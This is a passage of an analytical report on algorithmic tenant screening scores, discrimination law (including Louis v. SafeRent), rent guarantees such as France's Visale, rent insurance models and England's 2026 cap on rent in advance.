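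The company could equalise the errors instead, so that the score flagged 28 percent of payers and 62 percent of defaulters in each group. But then 11.6 percent of flagged tenants in group A would default, compared with 15.4 percent in group B. A landlord who asked every flagged tenant for the same deposit would overcharge those in group A relative to those in group B.

A little algebra shows why the conflict is general. In a group of N tenants, suppose a share p default and the score catches a share s of them, so it flags spN defaulters. If a share v of all flagged tenants default, the score must also flag spN(1 − v)/v payers. Dividing by the number of payers, (1 − p)N, gives the share of payers flagged by mistake:

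f = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If the same share of flagged tenants default in two groups, and the score flags the same share of defaulters in each, then the group with the higher default rate will also have a larger share of its paying tenants wrongly flagged. All three rates can be equal across the groups only if both groups default at the same rate or the score never flags a tenant who would pay, and no tenant score comes close to avoiding such errors entirely.

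There is a good case for making a flag indicate the same risk in every group when setting deposits, because the deposit is supposed to cover that risk. The 173 payers in group B would still have to put up money because people with similar records default more often. But equalising the errors would normally require a different cut-off for each group. If the groups are racial, the landlord would then be treating applicants differently by race, which is the most obvious kind of discrimination the Act prohibits.

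The default rates may also be misleading. If landlords take group B's tenants to court sooner, a model trained on eviction filings will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Flagged tenants could then have the same chance of a filing in both groups but a lower chance of serious arrears in group B.

How landlords use the score probably matters more than which fairness standard the company adopts. Under the blanket rule, each group pays 500,000 in deposits. If landlords waive the deposit for unflagged tenants and change nothing else, group A pays 100,000 and group B pays 200,000, so both gain, though group A gains more. If landlords instead charge each flagged tenant the formula's deposit of about 3,070, group A pays about 307,000 and group B about 615,000. Group B as a whole would need 23 percent more cash than it does now.

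### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent. The property manager Metropolitan Management Group refused her application for a flat because her SafeRent Score was too low. The score, which ran from 200 to 800, counted debts unrelated to housing but not the voucher. *AI + Tenant Screening*, by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports that Louis offered references, including one from her landlord of 17 years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. Louis ended up in a more expensive flat in an area with more crime.

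In May 2022 Louis sued with Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder. A different landlord had refused Douglas after a SafeRent check, then accepted her on appeal. Louis and Douglas argued that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, and on voucher holders of any race, whom Massachusetts law also protects.

The argument about vouchers is strong because a voucher reduces the landlord's loss when a tenant defaults, and a score that ignores the voucher greatly overstates that loss. At a rent of 1,000 a month, a tenant with Louis's voucher pays only 310, so if she missed five months, the landlord would lose 1,550 instead of 5,000. The landlord in the running example, who tolerates an expected uncovered loss of 260, would need no deposit from her unless her risk of default was above about 17 percent, and even the flagged tenants' risk is only 13.5 percent. The landlord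 would still bear the cost of damage, and the housing authority can stop paying its share, as it did for Randy Dillard Sr. when his ceiling collapsed.

SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only supplied scores and that landlords made the decisions. The CDIA supported SafeRent. The federal government argued in a statement to the court that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies.

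On 26 July 2023 Kelley allowed the claims under the Act to proceed. The Act prohibits making housing unavailable because of race, and Kelley held that this wording concerns the consequences of an action, whoever makes the final decision. Landlords chose the minimum score, but they could not change the algorithm or see how it weighed each fact. According to the plaintiffs, SafeRent therefore effectively controlled who was accepted.

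The companies also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on which applicants landlords had refused. Kelley thought the gaps in credit scores were enough at this stage, since a policy that relies on credit scores will predictably exclude more people with lower scores. The plaintiffs could hardly give more precise figures while SafeRent kept its weights secret. Kelley accepted that SafeRent had not created the underlying inequality, but found that the company had chosen to rely on it. She dismissed separate claims under the state's consumer protection law because the alleged conduct was not egregious enough.

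A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore means that people can sue a screening company over its score, but not that SafeRent's score discriminated. SafeRent might have shown at trial that the score predicted landlords' losses well enough to justify its effects, but the parties settled first.

### The settlement and its limits

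Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million while denying wrongdoing. Of this, $1.175 million was for the voucher holders, minus administrative costs and awards of up to $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas. The rest was for the plaintiffs' lawyers, who received nearly $1.1 million, according to Law360's *Louis et al v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC et al*. The court approved the settlement on 20 November 2024.

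SafeRent also agreed to change its product for five years. Landlords who use the "affordable" version now get an applicant's records without a score or a recommendation. To get a score from the "market" or "no-credit" version, a landlord has to certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent can start scoring voucher holders again if the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, a civil rights organisation) or another body that both sides accept finds a score valid for them.

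However, the agreement still lets SafeRent give landlords a voucher holder's general credit score, such as a FICO score or the VantageScore that some of its clients use, as long as the report names the company that produced it. These scores have the racial gaps that the plaintiffs complained about, and they also do not account for vouchers.

The settlement also does little for Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) limits the classes to people who used vouchers and sought homes in that state. Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the classes, describes the settlement as protecting voucher holders in Massachusetts. The changes to the product may also apply outside Massachusetts, since the agreement applies them to SafeRent's customers without mentioning any state. The changes had to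 begin within a year of signing, so they should last until 2029 or early 2030.

Nobody has published figures on whether voucher holders now find homes more easily. An experiment by So gives some reason for hope, because landlords who saw no score accepted more applicants with eviction records than those who saw one. But even without a score, a landlord who reads a bad credit report may still refuse the applicant.

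### The CrimSAFE case

The same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, did better in an earlier lawsuit. Its CrimSAFE product searched criminal records and showed landlords whether an applicant had a record in the categories they wanted to exclude. Carmen Arroyo had applied for her disabled son, Mikhail, to move into her building so that she could care for him. The landlord refused after CrimSAFE flagged a theft charge against Mikhail that a court had dismissed.

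The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut allowed the case against CoreLogic to proceed in its *Memorandum of Decision on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2019). After a trial, it ruled on 20 July 2023, six days before the SafeRent ruling, that the plaintiffs had not proved that CoreLogic itself denied anyone housing or made it unavailable.

The plaintiffs' appeal was still pending in July 2025, according to Karpinski. The federal government supported the plaintiffs, arguing that CrimSAFE put some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding drivers who had been in an accident.

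Kelley noted that the Connecticut court had heard evidence at trial and that its case concerned a different product. Customers had more control over CrimSAFE's results because they chose which categories of crime to exclude, while SafeRent's customers could only choose a cut-off on a score whose workings they could not see. A company that sets each tenant's deposit with a secret score would be in a similar position to SafeRent, so it should expect courts to hear claims against it.

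### When landlords have to guess

Supporters of scoring can reply that landlords discriminate more when they know less about individual applicants, because they judge each applicant by the average of a group. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

The two groups in the running example show how much harm this could do. With a one-month deposit, the landlord can accept a risk of up to 6.5 percent. If the landlord knows only the average risk of each group, 5.5 percent for group A and 7.5 percent for group B, the landlord accepts group A and turns away all 500 people in group B. With the score, the landlord would see that 300 of them have a risk of only 3.5 percent and could let them move in without a deposit. Landlords may also be wrong about the averages. Rejecting people by group average is illegal if the groups are racial, but an applicant who never gets a reply to an email has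 no easy way to prove it.

*Enforcement Risk and Screening in Rental Markets* (Arefeva, Hu and Timmins, 2024) found evidence that property managers discriminate in this way. American states suspended evictions during the pandemic and let them resume at different times. The study combined these dates with a nationwide experiment in which property managers received more than 25,000 inquiries about homes. Managers discriminated more while they could not enforce evictions. They answered about as many inquiries as they otherwise would, but replied to fewer African American applicants and more white applicants, which also affected who eventually moved in.

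Arefeva and colleagues calculate that choosing tenants this way, though illegal, was profitable for the managers. That fits statistical discrimination better than simple prejudice, which has no obvious reason to vary with eviction rules. Managers seem to have relied more heavily on race as a guide to risk when they stood to lose more from a default.

This is good evidence that discrimination depends on what a landlord could lose. It is much weaker evidence for tenant scores, because the suspensions changed the cost of a default, not how much managers knew about applicants. The managers were also answering first inquiries, which usually come before anyone orders a screening report, so a score would usually arrive too late to help an applicant who never got a reply.

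Scores might still help if applicants could attach one to their first message. Researchers could test this by sending matched inquiries under names that suggest different races, some with a good score attached and some without. If the score narrowed the gap in replies, the supporters' argument would be much stronger. Researchers would then have to weigh that benefit against the effect on applicants with poor scores, since leaving a score out would suggest that it was poor. The result for evictions also suggests that a guarantee could reduce discrimination by reducing the landlord's loss.

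### Federal law in late 2026

The Supreme Court ruled in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that people can sue over disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. It also ruled that a racial gap is not enough by itself, and that the plaintiff has to identify a policy that causes the gap.

In a 2013 rule, the federal housing department, HUD, had set out how such cases should work. The plaintiff must first show that a practice has, or predictably will have, a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest, such as limiting losses from missed rent. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest as well.

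On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its disparate-impact rules (HUD, 2026). It argued that courts, not a federal agency, should decide what the Fair Housing Act means, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. Repeal would make the standard less predictable, but it would not end disparate-impact lawsuits, because HUD cannot overrule the Supreme Court decision that allows them. The law firm Nixon Peabody advised landlords to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects even if the rules are repealed (*HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, 2026).

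HUD's April 2024 guidance on tenant screening no longer reliably reflects the department's views. In it, HUD applied the Fair Housing Act to automated screening and, according to The Leadership Conference, agreed with housing advocates that screening companies can be liable. According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), HUD has since revoked guidance that it considers inconsistent with the Act's text, and it plans to prioritise intentional discrimination. The screening guidance is now in HUD's online archive. In December 2025, the Justice Department also repealed the disparate-impact parts of its rules for programmes that receive federal money.

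The government that backed Louis in 2023 is therefore unlikely to back a similar plaintiff now, which leaves more of these cases to private groups with less capacity than before. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) describes cuts and threats to federal funding that forced some local fair housing groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. Together with the Justice Department, these groups handled 20,805 discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. NFHA, which represents many of them, warns that the drop in complaints does not mean discrimination fell.

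### State and European law

Some states offer protection that does not depend on HUD. According to NFHA (2026), fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing, remain enforceable. Massachusetts law goes further: it protects people who pay with vouchers, allows disparate impact claims, and applies to anyone who helps a landlord discriminate. Kelley relied on the last provision when she allowed the state discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed.

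Consumer protection claims are less certain to succeed. They failed against SafeRent in Massachusetts, but a court in Washington, D.C. has since ruled that the district's consumer law covers the screening company RentGrow, as EPIC's *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable* reports. The court also held that the federal law on credit reports does not block such claims.

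The European Union approaches the problem mainly through data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions because a contract requires them or the person has consented, that person can ask for a human review and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

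The same reasoning probably applies to a tenant score that a landlord follows closely, so a screening company could not avoid these duties by formally leaving the final decision to the landlord. It is less clear whether a higher deposit is serious enough to trigger these duties, though for a household with almost no savings it would have the same effect as a refusal. The EU is also phasing in an AI Act that classes systems for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which might include some tenant scores.

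### What a landlord who varies deposits would have to do

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in the "terms, conditions, or privileges" of a rental, as well as discriminatory refusals to rent. SafeRent argued that Louis could not use this clause because she had never been offered any terms. Kelley disagreed, but the objection would not apply anyway to a tenant who had paid a higher deposit because of a score, since the deposit is one of the terms.

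| Law | What it would mean for a landlord who sets deposits by score |
|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act, intentional discrimination | Apply the same scale to everyone, with no exceptions based on race or another protected trait |
| Fair Housing Act, disparate impact | Be ready to show that the score predicts real losses, and that no fairer method would work as well |
| Massachusetts discrimination law | Do the same for voucher holders, which in practice means counting the voucher |
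| D.C. consumer protection law | Choose a screening company that can defend its reports, since the law can reach the company directly |
| EU data protection law | Where a score effectively decides the deposit, have a legal basis for it and let a person review the result |

The disparate-impact standard is the most demanding. To meet it, someone would have to compare how often each racial group pays a deposit, check that flagged tenants cost landlords more, and try alternatives such as ignoring medical debt. A landlord with one flat could not do this. Even a large one may not record applicants' race, and neither can see how a secret score is calculated. The screening company has the data and controls the model, which is a good practical reason to make it liable.

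This standard could also discourage landlords from using a score only to waive deposits, which is its gentlest use. Under that policy, 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B would move in without a deposit, and nobody would pay more than before. A plaintiff could still complain that group B gets waivers less often, because the law compares how a policy treats different groups, not how each group fared under the old policy. The landlord would have a reasonable defence if the score was accurate. But a cautious landlord might keep charging everyone a deposit, since lawyers seldom challenge a rule that treats all applicants alike, even though that rule keeps out more of the people with the least savings.

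## Sharing the risk and capping upfront payments

A landlord has much less need for a deposit or a risk score if someone else covers missed rent. The main alternative to predicting which tenants will default is to pool the risk, so that many people each bear a small part of the loss. Pooling suits missed rent because so much of it seems to be due to chance, at least in the French data. An insurer needs a good estimate of how many tenants will default, but doesn't need to know which ones.

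In the running example, missed rent costs an average of 325 per tenancy, but a landlord with one flat has a 93.5 percent chance of losing nothing and a 6.5 percent chance of losing 5,000. If tenants default independently of each other, an insurer covering all 1,000 tenancies can expect between about 50 and 80 defaults 19 times out of 20. That is a loss of about 250 to 400 per tenancy, which the insurer can build into its price.

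Small landlords will pay a lot to get rid of this risk. Private insurance in France usually costs 2.5 to 5 percent of the rent. At that price, the landlord in the example would pay 600 to 1,200 over two years.

### France's free guarantee

The French government's first plan, proposed in 2014, was a universal rent guarantee that would cover almost everyone, financed by a tax on rents. According to Bézy and colleagues, a parliamentary report put the cost at about €700 million a year, or roughly 1.5 percent of the rent on the homes covered. The government dropped the plan after internal disputes about the cost.

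In 2016 Action Logement, a public-private partnership run by employers' organisations and trade unions, launched the smaller Visale scheme instead. At first it accepted non-students under 30 and older employees who had recently moved for a job. It added students in 2018 and very low-paid employees over 30 in 2021. By the end of 2023 it had covered more than 1.2 million leases, and it was covering close to a third of the eligible leases signed each year.

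As of 2024, the rent could be no more than half of the tenant's income, and no more than €1,300 a month, or €1,500 around Paris. Students with no income were exempt from the income limit but had a lower cap on rent. The American household in the earlier example, whose rent is 54 percent of its income, would narrowly exceed the income limit.

A tenant applies to Visale before looking for a home and receives a certificate to show landlords in place of a guarantor. If a landlord accepts the tenant, both register the lease online. If the tenant then misses rent, the landlord can claim up to 36 months' rent from Visale, with no waiting period or excess. Visale also covers damage.

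The tenant still owes the money, but now to Visale, which usually tries to agree a long repayment plan and recovers only about 20 percent of what it pays out. With an average claim of €2,500 and claims on 6 to 7 percent of leases, the scheme pays on average about €160 per lease, or €130 after recoveries, plus legal and running costs.

The planners of the universal guarantee assumed that the average default would last eight months and that the scheme would recover 7.5 percent of its payments. Visale's defaults have averaged five months, and it has recovered 20 percent. With Visale's figures, the planners' calculation puts the cost of universal cover at about €400 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because Visale's tenants are not typical.

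Bézy and colleagues found modest signs that riskier tenants were more likely to use Visale, and that landlords and tenants adjusted the rents they reported to stay within the scheme's limits.

### What Visale changed

To measure the scheme's effects, Bézy and colleagues compared people just under and just over 30, before and after 2016. Both groups faced the same housing market, but until late 2021 few people over 30 could use Visale. If the younger group's chances of renting improved more than the older group's, the guarantee is a likely reason.

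The share of younger people who were single and renting privately rose by about 0.9 percentage points more than it did among older people. The difference was 1.2 points in towns where Visale was most common. There was no difference in towns where nobody used it, so it is unlikely that some other national change helped the younger group. These figures average over everyone in the age group, including people who never used Visale, so the effect on those who did was presumably much larger.

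Census data show a gain of about 2 points among immigrants, compared with about 0.7 points for the whole population. Immigrants are less likely to have a relative in France who can act as guarantor, so a public guarantee should help them most.

The scheme also helped people move to richer places. Younger renters became 0.3 percentage points more likely to move to another town in a given year, and those who moved had lower incomes than earlier movers. Relative to the towns they left, their new towns had higher wages and rents than expected without the scheme. The additional difference in rents was about €0.20 per square metre, or close to 2 percent of the national average.

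Some of these gains may have come from other renters losing out. After 2016, people over 33 became less likely to move to towns where Visale was common, as did ineligible households that wanted the same kinds of homes as young single people. Those households' overall chance of renting did not fall, however. Visale seems to have brought some empty homes back into use in towns with low rents, but it partly changed who got homes where they were scarce.

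A tenant score would have the same problem. If ten people want one flat, any tool that makes one of them look safer to the landlord will make the other nine less likely to get it.

The French study measured who rented and where, not how much cash they needed. Visale replaces a guarantor, and French law already keeps deposits low. The study is therefore good evidence that insuring landlords helps tenants with weak applications rent homes, but not that it would persuade landlords who take large deposits to give them up.

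### Why voluntary insurance can fail

Visale can charge nothing because it has public funding, but an insurer without such funding has to cover its losses from premiums. Suppose the insurer offers to cover any of the 1,000 tenants for 325, the average loss. Landlords who have bought the score know that the average loss on the 700 unflagged tenants is only 175. If many of these landlords decline cover for unflagged tenants, the insurer is left mostly with the 300 flagged tenants, whose average loss is 675, and has to raise its price. This is adverse selection, the tendency of riskier people to take up an offer priced the same for everyone.

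Better scores would make this problem worse. The insurer could also use the score and charge 675 for flagged tenants, but then nobody would share those tenants' extra risk. The pool would not necessarily collapse, because many small landlords might still pay 325 to avoid a possible loss of 5,000, as French landlords do.

Abramson and Van Nieuwerburgh tested insurance in the model of the American rental market in which landlords set deposits by risk. If a tenant who has paid a premium defaults, the insurer pays the landlord for a limited number of months. When the insurance was open to everyone, the insurer lost money at every premium they tried. Raising the premium reduced the loss at first, but beyond a certain point it drove away safer tenants and caused more defaults among those who stayed.

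Moral hazard added to the losses. When the insurance was free, the share of renters who defaulted each month rose from about 2.4 to 3.4 percent, because people with cover had less reason to save or to choose a cheaper home. The rate rose even though insured tenants in the model could default only if they had little money, poor earnings or a very large medical bill, conditions that a real insurer would have to check.

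### Public, private and compulsory cover

In the model, insurers can break even when they choose their customers or when the law makes everyone join. The table lists the schemes that broke even and the premium each would charge a tenant paying $1,300 in rent.

| Scheme | Who is covered | Premium | Cost per month | Months covered | Homelessness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | None | $0 | 0 | 1.42% |
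| Private | Renters with over $4,000 and good, steady earnings | 8.6% of rent | $112 | 3 | Almost unchanged |
| Public | Renters with under $4,000 | 5% of rent | $65 | 4 | 1.33% |
| Compulsory | All renters | 1.125% of rent | $15 | 3 | 1.27% |

The private insurer has to pick people who are unlikely to need its coverage. Only about a tenth of new renters buy its policy, and hardly any of them would otherwise have become homeless. Abramson and Van Nieuwerburgh note that real insurers of this kind are also rare and restrict who can join.

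By contrast, the public insurer takes only renters with little money. It pays out more than it collects, but the model counts savings on shelters and other services as part of its income. The assumed cost to the government is $1,775 a month for each homeless household. The real cost may be much higher in expensive cities. Columbia Business School quotes Abramson as saying New York spends $50,000 a year on each person in its homeless system. A housing agency would still show a loss if another department kept the savings.

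Compulsory insurance is cheap because safe tenants can't leave the pool. In the running example, with a compulsory premium of 325, each of the 700 safer tenants would pay 150 more than a premium based on their own risk, or about 6 more a month over two years, and each of the 300 riskier tenants would pay 350 less. If the premium replaced a deposit of 1,000, a safe tenant who would otherwise have to borrow the deposit at 20 percent interest might still be better off, but one with savings would not.

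The household from the earlier example has $300 in savings, so the private insurer would refuse it. The household could join the public scheme, but $65 a month is almost a third of what it has left after rent and utilities. It could manage the compulsory premium of $15 far more easily.

These premiums buy much less cover than Visale provides. In the model, each tenant gets three or four months of cover over a lifetime, whereas a single Visale default averages five months. Even the compulsory scheme reduces homelessness by only about a tenth.

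The model's results on adverse selection and moral hazard are much more certain than its exact premiums and homelessness rates. Both problems are familiar from other kinds of insurance, and Visale's records show signs of both. The premiums and homelessness rates depend on how tenants in the model respond to cover and, because the model fixes rents, on landlords using deposits to protect themselves. The claim that public insurance can pay for itself also depends on the assumed cost of homelessness.

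A government could also charge no premium and pay the rent of poor tenants who fall behind. In the model, this reduced homelessness slightly more than the public insurance did. But to stay within the same budget, the government had to offer about a fifth of households three months of help instead of four.

### Limits on deposits and advance rent

A cap on upfront payments lowers the cash a tenant needs without requiring risk prediction or insurance. But it leaves the risk with the landlord, who may respond by turning people away.

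Most deposits in England can be no more than five weeks' rent. Since 1 May 2026, under the Renters' Rights Act 2025, landlords there also cannot ask for or accept more than one month's rent in advance, or take any payment before both sides have signed the tenancy agreement, according to Crawley Borough Council's *Guide to the Renters' Rights Act 2025*. Tenants may still choose to pay early once the tenancy has begun. Each breach can bring a fine of up to £5,000, according to Fraser's *Landlords*, a letting agent's guide to the ban. According to the same guide, Scotland allows up to six months' rent in advance and Wales has no limit.

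Capping rent in advance can greatly reduce the money a tenant needs upfront. DPS's *Private Rented Sector Review February 2026* (2026), from a company that protects tenants' deposits, gives an average UK deposit of £1,195 and uses it to estimate an average monthly rent of about £1,035. A tenant at these averages now needs £2,230 for the deposit and first month's rent. If the landlord had asked for six months' rent in advance, the tenant would have needed £7,405, including the deposit.

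Most tenants were never asked for more than one month's rent in advance. According to English Housing Survey figures in Hardy (2026), an article for a landlord software company, about 626,000 private renting households paid rent in advance as well as a deposit in 2024–25. Most of them paid only one month, which is still legal.

According to Fraser's *Renters’ Rights Act*, the government justifies the ban by arguing that large advance payments price out people without savings. Landlords and agents reply that the payments let people with savings but weak applications compete. Both can be right, because the ban helps tenants who could pass the landlord's checks but not raise the cash, and harms those who relied on paying in advance because they couldn't pass.

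### England since May 2026

There is still little evidence on which effect is larger, and most of it comes from the letting industry. In Loc (2026), *Rent in advance ban creates access issues for tenants*, the head of the estate agency Connells describes a nurse with three children who had saved 12 months' rent and had always paid on time. The nurse had a poor credit rating, could no longer offer the money upfront, and became homeless. An executive at another large agency, LRG, reports similar problems among overseas students.

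The nurse's credit score was misleadingly low. Paying a year's rent upfront would have made up for it, but a cap prevents that. A score that included rent payments might also have helped, as might a public guarantee. This is a single case, so it can't show how common the problem is.

LRG suggests that such tenants find a guarantor. Overseas students often have nobody suitable in the country, so their remaining option is a company that acts as guarantor for a fee. In July 2026, new government guidance raised doubts about whether some of these companies' earlier contracts were valid, as Loc (2026) reports in *Rent guarantor contracts face legal uncertainty*.

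Landlords seem to have become choosier. *Letting agents tighten tenant screening following new law* (Loc, 2026) describes a survey by Goodlord, which sells tenant checks to letting agents. Just over half of the agents had become more cautious over the past year about which tenants they recommended. Among landlords, 26 percent were more likely to reject people they would once have accepted, and 31 percent would rather leave a home empty while looking for a safer tenant than accept a marginal one.

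The cap on advance rent may not be the main cause. On the same day, England abolished "no-fault" evictions, which had let landlords remove a tenant without giving a reason, and banned landlords from accepting offers above the advertised rent. A landlord who expects trouble removing a bad tenant has good reason to be careful, whatever the rules on upfront payments.

The share of tenants who felt optimistic rose from 20 to 37 percent in a year, according to Goodlord. This rise is weak evidence that applicants find it easier to get a home, because tenants who already have one gain a lot from stronger protection against eviction.

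LRG surveyed 650 landlords and tenants. More than half of the landlords expected the ban to bring riskier applications, and 17 percent were considering leaving the market. Fewer than a third fully understood the new limit, according to Property Reporter's *Renters' Rights Act risks leaving tenants with fewer options, research finds* (2026). LRG published the results less than three weeks after the ban began, so they mostly reflect expectations. The low awareness is a more immediate concern, because a cap does little if landlords ignore it, as many do in Ghana and Lagos.

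A better test would compare who managed to rent before and after May 2026 in England and in Wales, where landlords can still take any amount in advance. Researchers would want data on tenants' savings and credit scores as well as their incomes, to see whether people like the nurse lost more than people without savings gained. They would also have to separate the effect of the cap from the effect of the new eviction rules.

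### Stricter rules and stricter screening

American evidence also suggests that landlords screen more when the law gives them less protection. Ambrose and Diop used records of about 1.6 million leases from 2000 to 2009, mostly in large apartment complexes. They scored each state on how long landlords had to wait before ending a lease, whether tenants could withhold rent when landlords neglected repairs, how quickly landlords had to return deposits, and how much they could claim in small-claims court.

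Their main evidence of extra screening is that tenants defaulted less in the stricter states, even though higher rents there should have led to more missed payments. Large complexes in these states also had more empty homes, as one would expect if managers were turning more people away. They found no sign that landlords charged riskier tenants more rent, so someone who failed the checks probably could not get a lease by paying extra each month.

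States that regulate landlords strictly may also differ in other ways that help tenants pay, such as more generous benefits. The researchers therefore used each state's estate tax rate to predict how strictly it regulated landlords, assuming that the tax has no other connection with missed rent. That assumption is open to doubt, because states with higher taxes may also have better safety nets.

The extra screening may be fairly small. In the study's theoretical model, when one tenant in ten is a bad risk, moving from very lax to very strict rules raises the most that landlords spend on checking an applicant by about 7 percent. The study did not cover caps on deposits or advance rent, so it is only indirectly relevant to England's ban.

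Even so, the direction of the effect is plausible. Property managers favoured white applicants more when they could not enforce evictions, and landlords in Goodlord's survey say they have become more selective. In Abramson's model of the American market, making evictions harder raises rents because defaults cost landlords more. Such protections may still be worthwhile, since sitting tenants value them. But a government that adds to landlords' risk should expect them to screen applicants more closely, and may want to offer landlords some insurance.

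### Combining the three approaches

The approaches differ mainly in who bears the cost of missed rent and who is likely to miss out on a home.

| Approach | Who bears the cost | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits set by a score | Flagged tenants first, then landlords | People with poor scores and no savings |
| Deposits waived by a score, otherwise unchanged | Mostly landlords | Flagged tenants who can't raise the usual deposit |
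| Free public guarantee | The public | People just outside the eligibility rules |
| Compulsory insurance | All tenants, through premiums | Tenants who have used up their cover |
| Caps on upfront payments | Landlords, or all tenants if rents rise | People with savings but weak applications |

A cap works better with a guarantee. In Abramson and Van Nieuwerburgh's model, adding the public insurance scheme to a two-month cap on deposits lowers the homelessness rate from 2.16 to 1.80 percent. The rate is 1.42 percent with neither policy, so this insurance offsets only about half of the increase caused by the cap. Visale's much longer cover might do more. France already combines it with a low cap on deposits, and tenants there gained access without paying for the guarantee.

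Scores and guarantees are harder to combine. If private insurers use scores to choose their customers, the people who most need cover won't get it. A public scheme could instead use the score to save money by covering only the tenants it flags. In the running example, landlords could waive the deposit for the 700 unflagged tenants, who cost them 175 each on average, while the scheme guaranteed the rent of the other 300. It would pay out about 202,500, compared with 325,000 if it covered everyone.

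But flagged tenants would then be the safer choice for landlords, because their defaults would cost landlords nothing. Some of the 700 unflagged tenants might lose out on homes to them, much as older renters in France may have lost out to people with Visale. The scheme could avoid this by having landlords cover roughly the first 1,300 of each default. A flagged tenant would then cost a landlord about 175 on average, the same as an unflagged one, and the public would pay about 150,000.

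Scoring mistakes would also matter much less to tenants under this arrangement. A safe tenant wrongly placed among the 300 would get a guarantee instead of a waiver, but could still move in without a deposit.
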